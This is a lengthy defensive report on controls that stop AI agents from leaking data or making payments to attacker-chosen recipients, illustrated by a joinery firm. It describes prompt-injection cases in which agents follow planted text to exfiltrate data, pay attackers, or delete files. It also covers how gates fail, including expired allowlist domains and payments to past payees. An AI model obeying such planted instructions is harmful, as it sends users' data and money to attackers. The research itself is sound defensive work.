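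Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can keep such a list secure for a complex application. They proposed that sites approve each script individually with a one-time code that an attacker can't guess. The equivalent for an agent is to approve the account and not just the domain. Some services put the account in the address, as in `bigfiles.example/joinery/`, and the firm can list that path. CSP also allows paths, but they are unreliable because browsers, to protect privacy, stop enforcing them after a redirect. The firm's own code can check the full address every time, but a simple network proxy can't.

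More often, the login determines which account receives the data. A gate can then remove any key the agent supplies and add the firm's own, so that uploads can only go to the firm's account. FORGE, a monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, can add a credential to a web request after approving it. The service's sharing settings still need a separate check, because the assistant could upload the ledger to the right account and then share it with the wrong person.

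### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Security companies disclosed two flaws in 2025 that could have let attackers use planted text to extract data from widely used office assistants. One of them, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could get Copilot to send out a user's or organization's information without the user doing anything. According to Fortune (2025), the data at risk included emails, spreadsheets and chats, and the attack bypassed protections meant to limit users to their own files. Such protections control which files an assistant may open for a user, but not where the contents may go afterwards.

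Aim Security, which found the flaw, told SC Media that it scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Microsoft also told Fortune that it was adding more layers of defence.

ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4. The planted text could arrive through Web-to-Lead, a form that lets website visitors submit their details as a sales enquiry. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Noma Security, which found the flaw, blamed weak checks on what entered the model's context, a model that acted on it too readily, and a way around the Content Security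 Policy.

TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* says that Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and that Salesforce had deployed patches by 8 September. Salesforce regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. It also began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on agents' output, so agents can no longer send output to unlisted addresses.

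An expired domain is dangerous on an allowlist because whoever registers it next inherits the approval. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues studied the security policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time and found that attackers could bypass even seemingly secure lists through expired or mistyped entries.

Salesforce's fix works even when the model follows planted instructions, as models still do. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran 169 test attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with real email, chat and web connections. The attackers' goals included sending out protected files and a summary of the inbox. Across five models from early 2026, 10.7% to 29.6% of the attacks succeeded.

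According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, each entry in the Trusted URLs list applies across the customer's whole Salesforce organization, not just to its agents, and administrators can use wildcards. If someone adds an address so that a page can display pictures, agents are therefore also allowed to send data there. Where possible, a firm should give its agents a separate, shorter list.

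### Which sites a browser agent may use

A browser agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to the bank and the company mailbox. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin (a combination of `https` or `http`, host and port) from reading pages from another. An agent that reads one site and types into another can carry data across that boundary.

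*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's approach, which keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read from read-only origins, and it may read, click and type on read-writable ones. If the joinery firm asked it to order hinges, the ironmonger's shop would be read-writable and the manufacturer's data sheets read-only. The bank would be on neither list, so text planted in a data sheet couldn't get the agent to read the firm's balance. Chrome also hides embedded content, such as advertisements, from the model unless it comes from a listed origin.

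When the agent proposes a new site, a separate model, rather than an administrator, decides whether to add it to the list by judging its relevance to the task. That model sees information about the proposed action but not the text of web pages, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. It can still misjudge relevance, which makes the list less predictable than one the firm wrote. Chrome also applies two fixed rules. If the agent's model writes a web address itself, Chrome permits it only if the address is already known and public, because a made-up one could contain private data. Chrome also checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before the agent visits them.

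The first version tracked only the read-writable origins, so the separate limit on reading was still only planned in December 2025. Parker gives no figures for attacks stopped or legitimate tasks blocked. The lists also don't solve the shared-service problem. If the ironmonger's site has public reviews, an agent allowed to type there could put private data in a review.

Other browser agents have the same underlying problem. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated a theft of data across sites on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. It also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the attack, assuming a prompt injection succeeded. It didn't claim a working theft on those three, but the result suggests that Google's lists had not closed the gap in the version tested. The researchers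 reported their findings to the companies.

Companies can add their own limits. According to Google Cloud, employees signed in to Chrome already get their organization's access and policy rules, and auto browse, Chrome's task automation, works in that same browser. An administrator who blocks a site for staff would presumably also block it for an agent acting in their browser. Such a block would not depend on the model's judgement, but it would restrict employees as well as the agent.

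### Rules that depend on the data

With an allowlist of hosts or contacts, an agent can send a counterparty either anything or nothing. But Petra, an outside contact, should get the drawings and not the profit margin. A better rule would let staff receive anything and outsiders only what isn't confidential, but to apply it the software has to track which data went into each message.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that does this with labels. Each piece of data has a label giving the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the intersection of their sets. If the staircase drawing has the label {staff, Petra} and the cost sheet has {staff}, a summary of both has {staff}. Where *S* is the label on the outgoing data and *R* is the set of people who will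 be able to read it, the software permits the action only if

*R* ⊆ *S*.

An email to Petra about the drawing passes the test, and one that uses information from the cost sheet fails. The test would also have caught the April mistake, because saving a file in the shared folder adds Petra to *R*.

A model's output can depend on anything it has read, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of everything in the model's context. Once the assistant has opened the cost sheet, it can't write to Petra even about unrelated matters. To avoid this, FIDES hides restricted data from the planning model, which gets a variable name, such as `#file_1`, in place of the contents and can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. If planning requires information from the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so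 the firm's policy may allow it where it would refuse free text.

A second label records whether data came from a trusted source. By default, a stranger's email is untrusted, and the agent may not take a consequential action based on it. Costa and colleagues point out that the rule on readers can't by itself stop planted text from steering the agent. It only prevents a steered agent from giving data to people who aren't entitled to it.

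With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated injections. With the policy checks off, practical attacks got through. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls or when it calls them.

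FORGE has a narrower rule that blocks a combination Palumbo and colleagues call a toxic flow:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE refuses an action only if the action sends something outside, untrusted input influenced it, and it depends on sensitive data. To check this, FORGE records every message, tool call and result, links each one to whatever it may depend on, and follows the links backwards from the proposed action. It treats a model's message as depending on the whole conversation before it. The next table compares the rules on six messages from the joinery firm.

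| Message | List of staff and named contacts | Outsiders get only what their label permits | FORGE's toxic-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costs, to colleagues, after reading a customer's email | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The drawing, to Petra, with nothing confidential read | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The costs, to Petra, at the owner's request, with no outside material read | Passes | Refused | Passes |
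| The costs, to Petra, because of text planted in an email | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| A delivery date, to Petra, after reading the cost sheet and a customer's email | Passes | Refused, unless the cost sheet stayed hidden from the model | Refused |
| The public brochure, to a stranger | Refused | Passes | Passes |

FORGE's rule lets the owner send Petra the costs on purpose, but it doesn't catch the owner sending them by accident. A rule about data also doesn't replace a list of contacts, because it protects only confidential material. An assistant could send the brochure to thousands of strangers without breaking the rule.

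Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent with a set of classified files and an email tool. GPT-4.1-mini leaked in all five trials when only a written instruction prohibited it, and in none of five with the toxic-flow rule. Two configurations of an older military-style rule, which compares the agent's and the recipient's security clearances, also prevented every leak. The agent completed its ordinary task every time, but that task was to email an internal report to a colleague, which the toxic-flow rule can never block. The trials therefore don't measure how much legitimate mail to customers the rule would stop, which is what a firm would care about most.

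The larger test on AgentDojo does measure lost work. It used the benchmark's built-in GPT-4o agent, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each set repeated five times. In the results below, the software also used a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, repeating the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Additional control | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
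|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A list of tools that a model picks for each request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy, enforced by FORGE | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Unlike the toxic-flow rule, FORGE's own policy in this test checks each action separately, including whether the user asked for its effect and whether its destination came from an acceptable source, so the agent can still act after reading something untrusted. Even so, the policy prevents the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it otherwise would.

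The score of 33.2% seems to conflict with Costa and colleagues' claim that FIDES completes more tasks. This is probably because Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's policy to the benchmark's standard agent, apparently without the planner that hides data in variables. Without that planner, untrusted text enters the model's context with the first tool result, and FORGE refuses consequential actions after that. The score is therefore a fair measure of the policy without the hiding, but a poor measure of FIDES as designed. Each team also set up the rival approach it tested its own system against, so a firm choosing between the systems would want an independent comparison.

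When Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks as successes if FORGE had blocked their actions, the success rate for both policies fell to 0.3% or less. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check in that set-up. Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak applied an allowlist to the same kind of output.

Tran and colleagues propose even more specific permissions. An agent could send nothing without a grant that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose, so medical details could go to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service. The enforcement software could also remove the offending part of a message instead of refusing the whole message, so the staircase reply could have gone to all twelve people without the margin. They haven't tested this design, and they leave open how finely to divide the grants.

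All of these rules need someone to label the data. A small firm can label most of its data by allowing a file's contents to go only to people who can already open the file, though a cost sheet saved in the wrong folder then gets the wrong label. Text that a person types has no file permissions to base a label on. FIDES treats the user's own messages as public by default, so if the owner pastes the firm's margin into the chat, the assistant is allowed to send it to anyone.

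## Recipients taken from the user's request or from past records

The joinery firm's payee list is out of date whenever the firm buys from someone new. If the owner tells the assistant to pay a new glazier £300 and types in the account number, a fixed list blocks the payment even though the owner explicitly authorized it. The alternative is to judge a recipient by its provenance, meaning whether the value in the recipient field came from the user, a trusted record, or content the agent read.

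*NOMOS*, an October 2026 preprint by researchers at the company Corners, tests such a rule on a simulated bank account. The agent may pay an account only if the user named it in the conversation or it appears in the transaction history.

```
named   = accounts in the user's own messages
history = accounts in the bank's transaction records

if recipient in named or recipient in history:
    allow
else:
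    refuse, and return the rule to the agent as an error
```

The software fills both sets from the user's messages and from fixed fields in the bank's records. Nothing the model writes can add to them, so the gate still refuses an account even if planted text convinces the agent that the owner has approved it. Under two companion rules, the agent may set only a password the user supplied, and may make changes only if the user's own messages ask for a change.

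Most recipients are probably matched from past records, because people seldom type account numbers. They write "pay the timber merchant" and expect the assistant to find the number. A merchant paid last month is allowed without anyone having added it to a list, and each new payee enters the records with its first payment.

### A bill from a new supplier

This rule stopped the "Emma Johnson" payment planted in the December bill. But the account of the company that sent the bill also appears only in the file, so the gate blocks the payment the user asked for too. The bill stays unpaid until a person accepts the new payee.

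Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, describe the same dilemma for a coding agent that a user asks to "add one dependency" (a ready-made software package). The user hasn't named a package, so the name has to come from a public catalogue. A rule that accepts only names from the user blocks the task, while one that accepts names from the catalogue also accepts the attacker's package. A rule about where a payee came from leaves the same two options, unless the software can find out who wrote which part of the bill.

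### AgentDojo and the banking results

The bill task comes from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email, files and a calendar. Researchers pair each ordinary task with an attacker's goal and hide the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read. For most goals, AgentDojo checks the final state of the simulation after the agent runs to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

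These runs measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. Runs without an attacker measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. A good gate lowers the attack success rate without lowering benign utility much.

AgentDojo has no written policy for a gate to enforce, so the Corners team wrote a page of rules for each simulation. Their first banking policy required the user to confirm payments, which AgentDojo's simulated user can't do because it gives one instruction and never answers questions. They replaced that clause after looking at runs without attacks, so the banking figure for ordinary tasks is probably slightly too favorable.

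The banking test paired 16 tasks with nine attacker goals and ran every pair twice, for 288 attacked runs. The agent used gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model. The team also ran Progent, a system that has a model write rules for each task, and three defences that come with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
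| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting: mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request to the model | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter: offer only the tools the task seems to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with model-written rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| The gate, with its three banking rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

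Spotlighting and repetition add almost no overhead, but about a third of the attacks still worked, which is too many for an agent with access to a firm's bank account. Like a list written in the prompt, they can't stop a call once the model has made it. The tool filter removes tools for a whole task, so it also removed some that the agent legitimately needed.

In 122 of the 288 runs, the agent tried to pay the attacker or set the attacker's password, and the gate refused every time. The absence of successful attacks with the gate was therefore not due to a cautious model. The team also wrote a second attack against their own rules, in which the planted text claims that the user approved the payment and that the payee is already known. It succeeded in 34.7% of runs without the gate and in none with it. An outside team trying to break the rules would be a harder test.

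The loss of 8.3 points on ordinary tasks is uncertain. It comes from 16 tasks that the team ran three times each, and the 95% interval extends from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The gate refused only three payments in those runs. Two were for the genuine bill from a new payee, which is the one clear harm from the gate. The third was a refund that the agent had wrongly addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the loss came from runs in which the gate refused nothing, so much of it may be chance.

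### Why the wording of a request is not enough

Progent also checks each call with ordinary code, but a model writes the rules from the user's request. This gives the narrowest permissions when the request is specific. The 5.6% in the table represents 16 successful attacks, all in tasks whose wording contains no account number. Nine were in a task to pay a bill "like last month", three were in the task that names the bill file, and four were in refund tasks. A model can work out from such wording that the agent needs to send money, but it has no account number to put in the rule, so the rule allows payments to the attacker's account as well as the real one.

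The transaction history contains the missing account for last month's bill and for the refunds. It doesn't contain the account for the bill-file task, and there the gate prevents the attack only by blocking all payments.

The rerun was only a partial test of Progent. The team could use only the version with model-written rules, because the public code includes no hand-written ones, and the same 26-billion-parameter model wrote the rules and ran the agent. According to *NOMOS*, Progent's own paper reports an attack success rate of 1.0% with model-written rules and zero with hand-written ones. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) also ran Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79% without a defence. A better model evidently writes better rules, but it still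 can't get an account number from a request that doesn't include one.

### Payments to people the firm already knows

The gate's count of zero includes only attacks that reached the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 runs, planted text still caused a payment that the user hadn't asked for. One of the attacker's goals is to receive a payment whose details include the account number of a friend with whom the user recently had pizza. In these 8 runs, the agent sent the money to the friend or, in one case, to another past payee. The gate allowed the payments, which totaled $710 in simulated money, because the recipients were in the history.

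The same thing happened with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled $41,250. Four of those payments were for $10,000 each, all made during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

The rule against unrequested changes should have stopped these payments, but its code treats a payment as requested if the user named the payee or the payee is in the history. For payments, the rule therefore repeats the recipient check. Closing the gap requires a rule that ties each payment to a request for that specific payment. The Corners team hasn't tested such a rule. At the joinery firm, "pay the December timber invoice" would permit one payment, to that merchant, for no more than the invoice amount, and the software would then mark the request as used. The gate already does something similar in a simulated airline, where a customer's "yes" covers one change.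 If the booking call fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying.

An attacker can also get into the firm's transaction history by sending it a penny, and a careless rule would then treat them as a known party. AgentDojo doesn't test this attack, because its attackers can change the text in existing records but can't create new ones. *NOMOS* suggests limiting which entries count by the payment's direction, its age, or whether the user confirmed it. If the firm counts only accounts it has paid, the attack fails, but the assistant can no longer refund a customer who has only paid the firm.

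### Assistants that act on what they read

The rule hinders some jobs much more than others. In the other three simulations, the gate applied the same test to web addresses, chat channels, files and calendar guests, and generally blocked actions involving any that the user hadn't named.

| Simulation | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
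|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Office | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

With the rule on, the Slack agent completed 3 of 21 tasks, down from 19. A typical Slack task is to summarize an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. A team that lost this many tasks would soon turn the rule off. The losses in Slack and the office are too large to be chance, but those in banking and travel may be.

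The gate appears to have little downside in travel partly because one of its rules is weak. For new calendar events, the gate checked only whether the user had asked for some change. The user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let an attacker's fake hotel booking into the calendar. The other four successful attacks in travel involved no tool calls, because the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer.

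Checking whether the user named a recipient or file is also harder than it sounds. In two office runs with Llama, the agent deleted files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because the gate matched the file names to the "1" and "2" of a numbered list in the user's message. In another run, with gemma, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the gate blocked it and the agent then deleted file 1 instead. Accidental matches like these are unlikely with full account numbers and email addresses, so a firm should match on those.

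### Separate rules for separate fields

A rule about recipients doesn't check the other fields of a call, but some systems track the origin of every value. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed in 2025, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts details from emails and web pages when the program needs them. As the program runs, CaMeL records each value's sources and its permitted readers, meaning the people who may see it. A policy can then require that a recipient came from the user, or refuse an email if the recipient isn't among the permitted readers of its contents. The second check works much like the reader labels in FIDES.

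Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, explain why the fields of a call need different rules. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. In the legitimate call, the recipient comes from the user and the body comes from the page, while in an attack both come from the page. Software that records only that the call depends on an outside page treats both calls the same, so it must either block the legitimate one or allow the attack.

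Their system, PACT, gives each field a role. A *target* is a recipient, a web address or an account, *content* is text such as an email's body, and other roles cover commands, passwords, search terms and settings. Each value has a trust level, with the user's own words above data from internal tools and internal tools above web pages and other outside text. Writing *τ(v)* for the trust level of a value *v* and *O(v)* for the set of its sources, PACT lets *v* fill a field only if

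*τ(v)* ≥ *τ*<sub>min</sub> and *O(v)* ∩ *F* = ∅,

where *τ*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest trust level that the field accepts and *F* is the set of sources that it forbids. By default, a target needs at least the user's level of trust, while content may come from anywhere. A web page can therefore fill the body of an email but not its recipient.

When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all their sources and the lower of the two trust levels. This prevents an attacker's address from becoming acceptable by passing through a summary or a file. In a small controlled test, PACT stopped all attacks, but only 80% when Fan and colleagues switched off the tracking of sources across steps.

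With hand-checked labels, PACT made no mistakes on 17 constructed cases, which mostly confirms that its logic is right. On AgentDojo, software had to work out the roles and sources. In a separate check on 20 real tools, the software got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right. The table shows ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
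| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack on these three models, but that is weak evidence because the test had only 27 attacks and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. PACT's advantage of 8 to 16 points over CaMeL on ordinary tasks is better evidence. However, PACT could lose much of its protection if it assigns roles incorrectly. In a simulation in which it labeled every target as content, it stopped only 40% of attacks.

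CaMeL reduces task completion, but the size of the reduction varies so much between papers that it is hard to give a single figure. According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL's own paper reports 77% of tasks completed with CaMeL and 84% without it in the main configuration, and losses of 3 to 32 points across six configurations. With GPT-4o-mini, Fan and colleagues measured 31% with CaMeL and 60% without it, while Wang and colleagues measured 48% and 73%. The undefended agent's scores differ by 13 points between those last two papers, so only comparisons within one paper mean much. Wang and colleagues also found that CaMeL took 49 seconds per task, against 5 for the undefended agent.

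None of this lets the agent pay the new supplier's bill. PACT's defaults treat the account in the bill as outside text, which can't fill a target field. Even a payee from the transaction history seems to be rejected, because data from an internal tool ranks below the user's words. But PACT lets a trusted procedure certify a value for one kind of field, so the firm could use a ledger lookup or the owner's confirmation to certify the account.

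### Accepting the account on a genuine bill

AuthGraph, built by Wang and colleagues, accepts values from outside text if they come from the right tool. Before the agent starts, a planning model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools specifies which tool's output may supply each important field. If the user wants a trip booked, the flight code must come from the flight search. In their example, an attacker plants the code EVIL-123 in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book it. AuthGraph blocks the booking because the code isn't in the flight search results.

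With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79% without it. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%.

These figures are much better than PACT's or CaMeL's, but they exclude cases like the firm's bill. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the planner lists the file as a proper source for the account. The genuine account then passes, and so does one that an attacker has planted in the same file. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure of the defence, because the user chose to trust the file and blocking the value would override that choice. They excluded two such cases, out of 60, from their AgentDyn results. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the firm from invoice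 fraud, which works by getting a false account number into a document that someone has good reason to trust.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses evidence of who wrote the document. For each task, a model reads only the user's request and picks a rule for every sensitive field. Depending on the rule, the value must come from the request itself, from a source the user named, or from protected records such as the log of past payments. A named source counts only if the platform can authenticate it, for example through a verified sender address. Ordinary code then checks that the whole value appears in an accepted source.

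If the owner says "pay the bill the glazier emailed", and the bill came from the glazier's authenticated address, the account number in it should pass. A number in someone else's email doesn't pass, even if the email claims to be from the glazier. But if a thief has broken into the glazier's real mailbox, a false number sent from there passes too. To keep the payment log trustworthy while the agent works, the scheme also requires every value that goes into the protected fields to come from the platform or to have passed the same check.

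Ma and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.2% to 0.3% across four models on AgentDyn. With their defence, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Two of the five researchers also helped write AgentDyn, so a test on open-ended tasks written by others would be useful.

A data-flow constraint can be more specific still about where a value came from. *Environment Steering* treats every tool call and result as a row in a database, and a rule can require a field in one row to match a field in another. Its example is a shopping agent that may add a product to the cart only if the product's number comes from the matching row of the user's order history. A version for the bill might look like this:

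```
SOURCE REQUIRED ReadBillOutput B
SINK PaySupplierInput P
CONSTRAINT B.file = 'bill-december-2023.txt'
       AND P.payee_account = B.payee_account
ON FAIL RETRY('Use the account in the payee field of the December bill')
```

This constraint allows payment to the account in the bill's payee field and blocks payment to one in a planted paragraph elsewhere in the file. It works only if the bill has a payee field, as an electronic invoice does. If a model has to pick the account out of a scanned page, planted text can influence the choice. The constraint also doesn't detect an entirely false bill. The firm could require the account to match its supplier ledger too, but that would bring back an allowlist that doesn't include the new glazier.

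When a call breaks the constraint, the software sends the agent the failed rule, the relevant records and the retry message, so it can correct the payment instead of giving up. In a comparison with nine other defences on four benchmarks, this approach reduced attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task completion by up to 12.7%. The researchers used a model to help generate a separate policy for each task, then checked the policies by hand. The results therefore show how well good rules can work, but not how a firm would get them for new requests.

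The next table applies the rules, as their designers describe them, to a first bill from the glazier.

| Rule | Genuine account, found only in the bill | Attacker's account, planted in the same bill |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the user or in the history | Refused | Refused |
| PACT's default rule for targets | Refused | Refused |
| AuthGraph, when the user names the file | Passes | Passes |
| ROPE, when the user names the glazier as the source | Passes if the platform can authenticate the glazier as the sender | Passes only if the attacker can write in the glazier's own message |
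| A constraint on the bill's payee field | Passes | Passes only if the attacker can change that field |

### Faults in rules that a model wrote

A firm with a written policy can have a model turn it into rules, as the Corners team did, but many of the model's drafts don't work. The team used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents that includes written policies for an airline and a shop. The model read each policy five times and proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Ordinary code then checked each rule against the list of tools and their fields, and found faults in 29 of the airline's rules and 7 of the shop's. After repairs, a majority vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

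The shop's policy tells the agent to identify the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The block included the two tools that look customers up, so the agent could never have used any of them. An airline rule required the customer's confirmation even for looking up a flight. When the team skipped all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake.

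The worst fault in a recipient check is a silent one. In AgentDojo, the bank's payment tool has a field called `recipient`, while the office email tool has one called `recipients`. The model attached a rule that reads `recipient` to both kinds of tool. Because emails lacked that field, the rule let every message through. In the office simulation, 7.7% of attacks succeeded with this set of rules, about the same as with no gate.

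The repair replaces the faulty rule with a broader one that reads any field naming a target. On Slack, this cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The earlier rules had interfered less with ordinary tasks because some of them weren't running.

With the repaired rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop. The Corners team measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules. The benchmark's creators wrote the airline and shop policies, so this result doesn't depend on rules that the team designed with AgentDojo's attacks in view. The team has published its rule files and reports but not the software, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't rerun the compiler.

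Some rules pass every such check and are still wrong. To find them, the team replays the rules over transcripts of an agent that worked without a gate. For each pair of a rule and a tool, the software calculates the share of calls in successful runs that the rule would have refused, and flags the pair if the share reaches 90%. In a third set of policies, for a telephone company, the model had turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbade payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. The same condition on the tool that reconnects a phone line would have refused none of 44 calls, so the team could remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the reconnection tool.

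The joinery firm could do the same with a year of bank payments before it switches on a provenance rule. The replay would show how often the firm pays someone for the first time, and so how many payments a person would have to approve. But a replay of honest payments catches only rules that refuse too much. A rule that reads the wrong field refuses nothing and passes the replay, so the firm should also try to pay an account it has never paid and see whether the gate stops the payment.

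## Payment cards: merchant categories and merchant locks

Checking where an account number came from works for bank transfers because the number is a field in the tool call, but a card purchase has no such field. When the joinery firm's assistant orders hinges from an ironmonger's website, it types the firm's card number into the checkout page, and the money goes to whoever runs that page. The firm's code may detect only that a browser is filling in a form. The card issuer, however, receives a message identifying the merchant before any money moves and can refuse the charge.

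### From checkout to settlement

The ironmonger's site passes the card details to its acquirer, the financial institution that submits its card transactions. The acquirer then asks the issuer, the institution that issued the card, to approve the charge, a request called an authorization. According to Increase, a company that issues cards for other businesses, the issuer can approve it, decline it or, if the merchant supports this, approve a smaller amount. The request travels over a card network, which may apply rules first. With the payment controls Visa sells, its network can decline a charge before the issuer receives the request.

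Stripe, a payments company, issues cards that businesses can give to agents. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes what happens when a request arrives:

1. Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the firm's spending controls allow the charge. If any check fails, it declines.
2. If the firm has registered a webhook, an address on its own server for such messages, Stripe sends the request there. Without a webhook, Stripe approves the charge.
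3. The firm's code has two seconds to approve or decline.
4. If the firm approves, Stripe sets the money aside until the merchant collects it. This collection is called the capture, and it normally happens within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows a sample $99 request from a merchant called Acme Supplies. The table lists what the firm can learn from such a request.

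| Fact | Is it in the request? |
|---|---|
| Merchant's name | Yes, as text |
| Merchant's line of business | Yes, as a four-digit category code (5045 for Acme) |
| Merchant's city and country | Yes |
| Amount | Yes |
| Which agent has the card, and for which order | Only if the firm attached these details to the card when it created it |
| The items in the basket | Usually not |
| What the owner asked the assistant to buy | No; the firm's code has to look it up |

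Some merchants send a list of the items purchased, but Stripe's *The Transaction object* describes such details as optional. They appear on the record of the settled charge, when it is too late to refuse the purchase.

If the firm's code doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's default rules, which the firm sets in advance to approve or decline. A firm that keeps its merchant list in this code should choose "decline", because otherwise a slow server could let through charges from merchants not on the list. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* warns that an approved charge doesn't show that the code is working, since the default rules can approve a charge after the firm's server has returned an error. In these cases the recorded reason is `webhook_timeout` or `webhook_error`. Two seconds is enough time to look up an order in a database, but not to ask the owner.

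### Permitted categories

The loosest of the three common controls limits a card to certain kinds of business. Card networks attach a merchant category code (MCC) to each merchant, and Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lets a firm list either the categories it allows or those it blocks. It can do the same with merchants' countries. Stripe's own example is a travel agent program whose card works only at airlines and hotels:

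```
spending_controls[allowed_categories][] = airlines_air_carriers
spending_controls[allowed_categories][] = hotels_motels_and_resorts
```

Suppose the joinery firm gives its assistant this card to arrange the owner's trip to a trade fair. The next table shows how the card would treat seven purchases.

| Purchase | Who charges the card | Result | Is that what the owner wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
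| A flight from the airline's website | The airline | Approved | Yes |
| The same flight from a travel agency that takes the payment itself | The agency | Declined | No |
| A train from the airport | The railway | Declined | No |
| Two nights at the hotel the owner chose | The hotel | Approved | Yes |
| Two nights elsewhere, because of text planted in a hotel review | Another hotel | Approved | No |
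| A spa treatment and drinks on the room bill | The hotel | Approved, within the spending limit | No |
| The fair's dinner, in a hotel banquet hall with a restaurant code | The banquet hall | Declined | No |

The agency's fare fails because the agency is the merchant, and travel agencies are not on the firm's list. The Alaska Department of Administration, for example, publishes code groups for its card programme that put airlines, hotels, travel agencies and railways in four separate groups. The firm could add travel agencies to the list, but it would then be approving every agency and whatever else those agencies sell. If an agency passes the card details to the airline, the airline is the merchant and the charge goes through. The assistant may not be able to tell from the checkout page which of them will be the merchant.

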